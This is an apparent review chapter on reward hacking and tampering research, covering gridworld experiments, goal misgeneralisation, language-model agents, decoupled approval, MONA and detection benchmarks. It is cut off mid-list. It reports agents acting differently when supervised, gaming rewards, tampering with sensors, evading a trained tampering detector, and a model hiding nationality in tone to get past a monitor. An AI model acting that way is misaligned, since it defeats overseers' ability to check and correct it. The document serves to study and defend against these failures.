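The boat race grid is a simple copy of the game with the lagoon. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows. Entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction adds 3 points to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. The performance score rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for anything else. The published code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, includes a test that compares a full lap with stepping on and off the same arrow square four times. Both take eight steps and earn a reward of 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, but the lap has a performance score of 8 and stepping back and forth has a score of 0. Because the observed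 reward is the same for both, it gives the agent no reason to prefer laps.

In the absent supervisor grid, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. The short path to the goal crosses a yellow square. Crossing it costs 30 points of reward if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, but it always costs 30 points of performance. In DeepMind's code the short path takes three steps and the long one nine, so they earn 47 and 41 points before any penalty. Averaging over episodes with and without the supervisor gives these scores for three simple policies:

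| Policy | Observed reward | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short path only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

The designers want the agent to take the long path every time, but the observed reward is highest for an agent that takes it only when someone is watching.

### What the first learning agents did

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. They ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was sometimes unstable.

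Both algorithms earned high rewards and low performance scores on all three grids. They took the short path when the supervisor was away, moved back and forth in the boat race, and used the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. On another grid, a square on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button off the direct route disables that square. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it.

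These agents were small neural networks that explored by moving at random, and the experimenters had to tune them carefully before they earned much reward. An agent could find the bucket without understanding sensors, by wandering onto the right square and having training reinforce what it had done. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the agents were seeking reward itself.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that it seems unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see, since the agent may have no way to know that the bucket only changes what it sees and isn't a device like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. They reply that real reward functions will often be wrong, so designers need agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They also point to methods that give an agent more information, such as decoupled feedback. Their reply justifies the test, but it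 also implies that an agent which knows only its reward can't be expected to pass. The 2017 results are best read as showing that the flaw in the reward is real and easy to find.

### Planners that can alter their own inputs

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested agents that plan ahead, rather than learning by trial and error as A2C and Rainbow did. In the standard model, an agent's actions affect only the world outside it. A "partially embedded" agent can also change some of its own parts, such as the memory that holds its reward.

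They extended AIXIjs, the demonstration in which a special square lets the agent overwrite its rewards with an enormous number. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agent knew the layout at the outset, except for the location of a dispenser that paid legitimate rewards. Different versions of the special square allowed it to alter different parts of the reward process:

- the reward signal, which then always showed the maximum;
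- the reward function, which then gave every state the maximum;
- the observations, which then showed the agent surrounded by gold;
- the observation function, which then made every location look like gold.

The agents used the square in all four versions. Those with little computing power sometimes failed to use it, but agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. An agent that looks five steps ahead can't detect the benefit of a square six steps away.

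Majha and colleagues had predicted these results using causal influence diagrams. A run with a reward that didn't depend on observations would have tested the predictions better, because in that run the agent should not tamper with its observations.

The planner, unlike A2C, picks the special square because it predicts a high reward there. But its programmers built it to maximise predicted reward, so its behaviour is not evidence that training produces such agents.

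### A correct reward and the wrong goal

All these agents had a reward that was faulty or open to tampering. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if something else always accompanies the goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

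The agent might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall where the coin used to lie. To find out which, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, but the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The same training run had taught the part that chooses actions to move right and the part that estimates reward to value being near the wall, both as substitutes for the coin.

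In a maze version, the cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the experimenters moved the cheese. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, so the training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

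Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that its path there be more probable under a model of a goal-seeker than under a model of an agent with fixed reactions. They checked the definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeker, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered.

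In CoinRun, the agent missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares helped further. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. If the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. For example, when α is 1%, the agent may reach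 the cheese in 99% of levels while pursuing the wrong goal.

The paper's remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An opponent program looks for levels with high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the opponent keeps moving it away from the corner, so the agent's losses are no longer rare. The paper proves that an agent within ε of the best result against a perfect opponent is also within ε of the best result on any mixture of the available levels.

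Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on three kinds of maze. With random training, the agent needed about 10% of levels to be informative on two of them and about 1% on the third. Selecting levels by regret usually required fewer. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible reward exactly, worked well even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. When the same method estimated the best possible reward from the agent's past results, it did worse than random training on one kind of maze, where agents rarely found a high-scoring route by chance.

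This approach assumes that the reward is reliable on the informative levels, which is not true in the tomato grid. An agent under the bucket already gets the highest possible observed reward, so its measured regret is zero and the opponent has nothing to correct. If anything, the method would select levels where the agent had not yet found the bucket. More varied training can teach an agent to pursue the coin because the reward depends on whether the agent reaches it, but more tomato plots with buckets would only give the agent more practice at using buckets.

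### Language models on the same grids

Language models have prior knowledge that A2C and Rainbow lacked, so they might guess the designers' aim from a grid's layout. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by converting the grids to text, with letters and symbols for the agent, the walls and other objects. At each step the model receives the current grid, the symbol for itself, the four possible moves and its last four observations and actions. It then reasons in writing and picks a move.

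The prompts include neither the goal nor the reward. Çağatan and Zhao withheld them partly because the models may have been trained on descriptions of these grids and might just imitate the approved behaviour. They also argue that designers can rarely list everything that counts as safe.

They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of the open model Qwen3-235B. The Instruct version answers fairly directly, while the Thinking version reasons at length first. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Each model played 100 episodes over 5 random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the average performance score.

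| Model | Tomato watering | Boat race | Absent supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 / 3.64 | −18.98 / −14.00 | 14.81 / 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 / 3.41 | 9.43 / 12.66 | 28.09 / 13.39 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 5.01 / 5.01 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 22.49 / 5.39 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 7.78 / 3.78 | 24.07 / 48.42 | 25.80 / 12.30 |

In tomato watering, three of the four models earned an observed reward at least twice their performance score. In the absent supervisor grid, all four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. In the boat race, Qwen3 Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two squares. In one episode, this loop began after step 36 and continued after the model wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

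Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game their rewards without any training on the task. The models often failed to do what the designers wanted, but most of these figures don't support the claim that they were exploiting the reward.

### Hacking or not knowing the task

An agent that hacks its reward should earn a lot of it, but in the absent supervisor grid the best model earned 28.09, when always taking the long path would have earned 41. The models lost reward by crossing the yellow square under supervision. The prompt did not include the penalty for crossing it, so they took the shortest route to the goal.

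The boat race figures are similar. The paper gives the highest possible observed reward as about 50, but that is the limit for 100 steps. DeepMind's code allows only 25 in the 50 steps these models had. Qwen3 Thinking came close to that limit by doing laps, as the designers wanted. GPT-5-mini moved in the kind of loop that exploits the reward, but on average it earned less than half as much as Qwen3 Thinking.

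To check whether the missing goal explained the results, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps. Its performance score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82. They describe its earlier behaviour as a clear exploit, but a model already exploiting the reward would have had little observed reward left to gain. Qwen3 Instruct had instead been doing poorly on both measures.

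They point out that Qwen3 Thinking reached 48.42 without any instruction, so a capable model can infer the task from the grid. That is a fair argument against blaming the prompt alone. However, the two models may also differ in how well they navigate a text grid, and a larger reasoning budget didn't help Qwen3 Instruct, which scored −10.2 with it. The experiment also covered only one model on one grid. The prompt didn't state the goal in tomato watering or warn about the yellow square.

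Tomato watering provides the best evidence of tampering, because the two scores differ only when a model uses the bucket. GPT-5-mini clearly spent time on the bucket square, but its observed reward of 13.26 was only about a quarter of the estimated maximum of 55, so it didn't stay there as A2C and Rainbow had been rewarded for doing. Qwen3 Instruct's two scores were identical on every seed, which suggests that it never used the bucket. It also kept the most tomatoes watered.

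A model that has no information about its goal or reward may reasonably infer that it has done well when it steps onto an unfamiliar square and every plant looks watered. A better test would tell the model to keep the real plants watered and explain that the bucket on that square only hides the dry ones. If the model still stood under the bucket, ignorance could no longer explain its behavior.

A model can also look safe because it misunderstands its environment. On the grid with the interruption square, a well-behaved agent walks through the square and leaves the button alone. Qwen3 Thinking did this and had a performance score of 41.27, close to the maximum. Its observed reward was only −1.64, because that measure includes interrupted episodes, in which the agent loses a point at every step, while the performance score leaves them out. Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning and found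 that it had mistaken the letter I, which marks the square, for an object to collect. After the square stopped it, the model concluded that it must have picked the object up. Because it didn't recognize the interruption, its high score doesn't show how it would act if it understood the square.

Misreadings affected other grids too. On a grid with lava, GPT-5-mini sometimes miscounted columns, concluded that it was below a safe gap, and walked into the lava. Scores on text grids therefore depend on both a model's intentions and its ability to read the grid, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

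### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained an older open model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, in four sizes (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters). They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts from the same start, four here, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this setup, the reward shapes behaviour whether or not the prompt mentions it.

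Before training, models of all four sizes did badly, with boat race performance scores between about −23 and −29. They showed no gap between observed reward and performance like the one that appeared later, so the training produced it. In the boat race, every size learned to move back and forth on one arrow square. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22, close to the limit of 25, with a performance score near 0. This is real reward gaming, unlike most of what the untrained models did.

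In the absent supervisor grid, the two smallest models ended with performance scores near zero and much higher observed rewards. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a performance score of about 10, while the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a performance score of about 25, but the computing budget ran out before its training had fully converged.

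Çağatan and Zhao explain these results as a failure to explore. In their view, a language model is competent enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so training locks in that behaviour before the model has tried anything safer. They tested several remedies:

- A more precise version of GRPO, called GiGPO, compares individual moves made from the same position. It led to the same behaviour.
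- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore and to question the obvious move delayed the unsafe policy but did not prevent it.
- A longer record of the model's own past, ten steps instead of two, made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, while one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

The payoffs suggest a simpler reason why these remedies failed. In the boat race, completing laps earns exactly as much reward as moving back and forth. A model that explored perfectly would discover the laps but have no reason to switch to them. Assigning credit to each move more precisely can't help either, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two behaviors.

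In the absent supervisor grid, exploration would help a model earn more reward, but it would lead to the wrong policy. The 14-billion model seems to have been on its way there. Its performance score of 25 is more than the short path can ever earn, so it must have taken the long path in some episodes. Both of its scores fit a model that always takes the short path when unsupervised and takes the long one in two thirds of supervised episodes:

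observed reward = ½ × 47 + ½ × (⅓ × 17 + ⅔ × 41) = 40,
performance score = ½ × 17 + ½ × (⅓ × 17 + ⅔ × 41) = 25.

The reported figures are approximate, and other mixtures of behaviour could produce similar averages. On this reading, the largest model had learned to behave better when watched, which the observed reward reinforces, and the smaller models did worse on both measures because they had not yet learned this. A larger model with unlimited exploration should end up at 44 and 29, so the gap between the two scores would remain.

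In two further grids, the observed reward and the performance score are the same. Models of all sizes learned to cross the lava grid. On the island grid, the smaller models showed a real failure to explore. They headed for the water, which ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for wandering about. Reaching the goal would have earned them far more, and one run of the 14-billion-parameter model found it. Better exploration could fix this, because a model earns more reward for the right answer once it has found it.

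The training runs left out tomato watering, so they provide evidence about reward gaming but not about tampering. GRPO can strengthen only what the model does in at least one of its attempts, and Qwen3 Instruct apparently never used the bucket in 100 episodes. A model with the same habits could train for a long time without discovering this form of tampering, even though it gives the highest reward on that grid and much simpler agents found it in 2017.

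## Experiments that test designs against tampering

In most of the gridworlds, an agent tampers by stepping on a special square, but the reward travels to the learning algorithm by a route the agent can't reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulator without that protected route. The simulator is a three-dimensional room with ordinary physics, and all feedback on the agent's performance has to come from objects in the room.

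### A reward made of two blocks

The object is usually a pair of blocks, a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them along one axis is the reward. To report a reward of 3, the simulator puts the offset block 3 units from the base block's original position. The agent then receives the current distance between the blocks as its reward.

The agent can push or throw either block. If it moves the offset block, only the next reading is wrong, because the simulator puts that block back at the following step. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong, because the simulator keeps measuring from that block's original position while the reading uses its current position. Pushing the base block 5 units away from the offset block adds 5 to every reward for the rest of the episode.

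Kumar and colleagues have in mind a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The blocks stand for the user, and pushing them stands for changing what the user reports. For example, the assistant might get its user hooked on games, because a user who wants only games is easy to satisfy.

The model behind the simulator is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. It extends the corrupt reward model of 2017 by letting the agent ask questions and by allowing other kinds of feedback than reward, such as ratings or demonstrations. At step t, the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ. The overseer's answer is

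true feedback = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ),

but the agent receives

observed feedback = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, true feedback).

The corruption function c depends on Sₜ₊₁, the state after the action, so the agent's action can distort the feedback that follows it. Designers can choose δ but not c. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent has just taken, and the feedback is the reward for it. The model also allows queries about actions that the agent hasn't taken.

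### Rating a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from approval, in which an overseer rates an action by its expected long-term consequences without waiting to see them. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to maximise the next rating and has no reason to prepare for later ones.

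The method then separates the action the agent takes from the one the overseer rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the overseer to rate the second, k. Training uses the rating to make k more or less likely. In the earlier theory of decoupled feedback, the house robot asked about the shower while it was in the kitchen, but here the agent asks about another action in the same state.

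In a version of one of the paper's examples, the agent can work, which the overseer rates at 1, or push the blocks, which the overseer rates at 0. Pushing the blocks adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. If the overseer rates the action taken, the agent observes 1 for working and 10 for pushing, so training favours pushing. If the agent instead draws the action it takes and the action to be rated separately, half of the ratings for each action contain the extra 10. The average is then 6 for working and 5 for pushing, so working keeps the 1-point lead the overseer intended.

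The general argument concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy π after each rating. With a learning rate α, the change is

change in θ = α × (observed rating) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely in state s. Suppose that the corruption adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the next state s′ but not on the query. Leaving out α, the expected change is

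E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)].

The next state depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently, so the second term splits into a product:

E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever θ is:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term remains, and it is the change the agent would have made without corruption. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the second term doesn't split and training reinforces actions that lead to a large c(s′). Separating k from a works even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering. However, the result holds only on average. Individual ratings still contain the corruption, which adds noise and can slow learning.

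### Which corruption cancels

The derivation assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and they don't claim that their own simulator satisfies it. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that flattery is helpful.

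Suppose the example involves flattery instead of pushing the blocks, and flattering adds 10 only to ratings of flattery. If the agent flatters with probability p, it is actually flattering during a fraction p of the queries about flattery, so flattery's average rating is 10p. Work still gets 1, so training discourages flattery if p is below one in ten and encourages it if p is higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still avoid tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, but they leave the proof to later work.

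Independent draws aren't quite enough for Q-learning either. The agent's policy changes during training, and in periods when it favours tampering, both draws are likely to be tampering. Ratings of tampering therefore tend to arrive when ratings are inflated, even though neither draw influences the other. Making larger updates for queries that the agent rarely makes corrects this. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times on a problem with two actions. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it and none with plain approval.

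### Apples behind a door

The main experiment used a task in the simulated room. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

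| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard training on a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

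The agent in the last row received its reward by a protected route, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The policy gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate and collected almost as many points.

Approval without decoupling produced most of the improvement over standard training. With a policy gradient, it cut tampering from 78% to 18% and raised the return from 1.0 to 13.4. An agent trained to maximize only its next rating won't cross the room to reach the blocks. It still tampered when the blocks lay on its way to the apples, then went back to collecting. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a short horizon alone therefore depends on where the opportunities to tamper are.

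The approval agents also had very accurate ratings, which came from a neural network that had learned the task from the protected reward. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and no person could rate that many actions, let alone that accurately. The comparison between plain and decoupled approval is fair, since both used the same ratings, but standard training did not have them.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. Its output reduced the agent's reward, and it ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had already learned to tamper. An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent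 tampered without the detector ending the episode. A detector's success on an agent trained without it is therefore weak evidence that it will still work once it is part of the reward.

For this reason, Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. They also warn that if an agent tampers openly at first and later learns to avoid detection, its designers will see the alarms stop and may think training has solved the problem.

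### Short horizons and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later based a method on the short horizon, called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They designed it to prevent tricks that take several steps, such as disabling a check first and exploiting its absence later. They worry that overseers may not recognise such a plan as bad even when they see it.

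An ordinary agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards.

A MONA agent maximises

r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer's foresight replaces the agent's. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick, even if it knows how. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal influence diagram. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer.

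MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn after taking it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually still notice and patch those systems' hacks.

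MONA also does not protect against a trick that the agent can complete in a single step. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, and the right size is harder to know as the agent becomes more capable.

### The camera and the two boxes

Farquhar and colleagues tested sensor tampering on a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox, based on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. The grid has a hole in the bottom left corner and contains two boxes. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

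The agent observes a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. An agent that leaves the camera unblocked gets slightly less than 1. An agent that first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight can get both boxes into the hole. Even if it uses all 50 steps, it observes a reward of 1.5, while the intended reward for the two boxes adds up to 0. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore always gets more observed reward by blocking the camera.

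The experimenters computed the best policy under the intended reward and used that policy's expected future return after each action as the approval signal. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. Hacking became more common as they lengthened the horizon. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

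They repeated the test with neural networks and PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from their released data. Agents with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Another run started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. Because the agent was already hacking when training began, MONA could not have reduced hacking in this run just by keeping the agent from ever trying it, as a training method sometimes can.

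If the camera is already blocked and one box is in the hole, pushing in the second still earns a reward of 1 immediately, and the approval subtracts nothing for it. So although MONA removes the reason to set up this situation, an agent already in it would still have a reason to push in the second box. The experiments never start this way because no box starts at the edge of the grid.

### Approval from a learned overseer

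The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and real designers won't have such a policy. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers took the time step, the state and the action as input. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other predicted the probability of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

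In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with the original approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps and the longest in the study lasted 3,072, while the original experiments used about a million. The agent's average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for wandering for 50 steps without scoring. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera first, so undertraining may explain both the absence of hacking and the low success rate.

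Heath makes the same point and adds that most configurations ran only once. With longer training, the agent could become competent, start hacking, or both. The classifiers may also have been too crude to teach the agent anything. Even in this favourable setting, the classifiers learned to recognise hacks from examples, which an overseer who can't tell a hack from honest work couldn't supply.

### Two tasks for a language model

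Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. The model received the same feedback under both methods, which differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that should pass them. Another language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The program's score is mainly the share of tests it passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but almost useless. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and its program just returned the input. Later in training, it usually repeated one test and wrote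 a program that returned a constant.

With MONA, the model received a lower observed reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. It had no reason to write easy tests, because the program's score didn't count towards the reward for writing them. It could still have cheated within the second step by hard-coding the expected answers. The original model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. They think this affected how it explored, so the result may not carry over exactly to a model trying its best.

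In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any reference to it in the summary. The experimenters rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality and relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

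The model with ordinary training scored above that limit and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Given two applications that were identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with doubts. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

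The task shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but it doesn't show that monitoring caused the code. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still didn't mention it and conveyed it through tone instead. The experimenters think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

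### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to estimate an action's future value might try to find out what happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues did this by giving each summary to a frozen model (one that was no longer learning), which decided on the loan. They used the score of that decision as the approval for the summary.

The hack returned when the model in training again expressed nationality through tone, the frozen model reacted to the tone, and the approval rewarded the result. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but the approval now included the consequences of the hack. In the causal influence diagram, this restores a path from the present action through a later state to the present reward. Using a frozen model stopped the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent could still learn to steer the frozen model.

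By the same reasoning, ways of producing approval can be ranked by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, she lets the agent finish in the real world and approves of each action according to the reward that followed, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

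A good forecast can cause the same problem even if no one observes an outcome. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well a loan summary will score. A trader who notices the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why. So a more accurate forecast of the observed reward doesn't always help MONA. The overseer's approval has to reflect whether the action makes sense to someone who wants the real task done.

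### Detecting tampered measurements

An overseer who could reliably recognise tampering could base rewards more on outcomes. The detector in the simulated room had labelled examples of tampering, but people won't have such examples for tricks they don't understand. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies detection without these labels.

Each of their four datasets has two parts. In the trusted part, the cases are simple and several yes-or-no measurements all agree with the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all yes when the truth is no, and the detector has no labels marking these cases. The detector is meant to separate these fake successes from real ones. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

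| Task | Measurements | Example of a fake success |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and description of the contents, in a short program | The code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the other two readings |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor on whether an AI system met a profit target | The system in the story forges the bank's website |
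| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Unrelated editing instructions happen to add all three |
| Function correctness | Between five and ten test cases | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first one, and both numbers are equal in every test |

The detectors are built on a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict that a camera will show a diamond, a model may have to work out whether the diamond is there, so its internal activity may contain the answer. Roger and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. But the same activity also encodes what the measurements will show, and in the trusted part the measurements always match the truth.

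One technique trains a probe to separate trusted cases, where nobody tampered, from cases where the measurements disagree. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond and the shine reading doesn't, for example, someone may have faked only the hardness reading. The hope is that complete tampering looks similar to these mixed cases inside the model. Another technique assumes that fake successes are stranger than real ones and trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones. A third removes the part of the model's activity that encodes whether all measurements are positive, then trains on the trusted cases using what is left.

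Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond task, and three did on the stories. The probe for failed tampering was the best on the stories and also beat the baselines on text properties. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness. Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true labels to see how well detection could work. They describe the techniques as close to this ceiling on the diamond task in one part of their paper and as not close in another. They call the best technique on the stories "far from perfect".

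Part of the difference between tasks comes from the underlying models. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, they scored 0.97 at predicting individual measurements for the diamonds, 0.92 for the stories, 0.84 for text properties and 0.77 for functions. A model that can't predict whether a program will pass a test may not contain much information about whether the program is right. The last two datasets also lack failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, which the probe for mixed readings needs. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques had a real weakness or the datasets were poor imitations of tampering.

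The function task is closest to what developers face, since training on test results is common, but even there the model sees the test cases in advance. All four datasets are also fixed, so no agent could adapt to the detectors. In the simulated room, the detector caught every case of tampering by one agent but failed against another agent that had trained against it. Roger and colleagues propose testing their own techniques in a similar way, with a reinforcement learning agent that gets more reward if it avoids actions the detector would flag.

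## Training experiments on language models

A fixed dataset can't show what a model learns to do once faking pays. The most direct way to find out is to let a language model grade its own answers and then train it on the grades. David Africa and Hans Ting did this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting begin with a short proof about any agent that can fake its reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards shrink by a discount factor γ. The proof assumes that faking always brings an observed reward of 1, that honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and that the agent can fake in every state. An agent that fakes at every step collects

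1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can collect more. An agent that works honestly for one step can at best fake from then on, so it collects at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, which is positive, so faking is always better.

The proof holds even if γ is 0 and the agent maximizes only its next reward, so a short horizon like MONA's gives no protection. But the assumptions rule out the agent getting caught. If the designers cut off the agent's access after its first fake, the third assumption would fail.

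A model whose own grade is its reward fits the proof closely, since it can fake success just by writing the top grade. Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The summaries got a ROUGE score, which measures how much of their wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

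- In the control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the external score.
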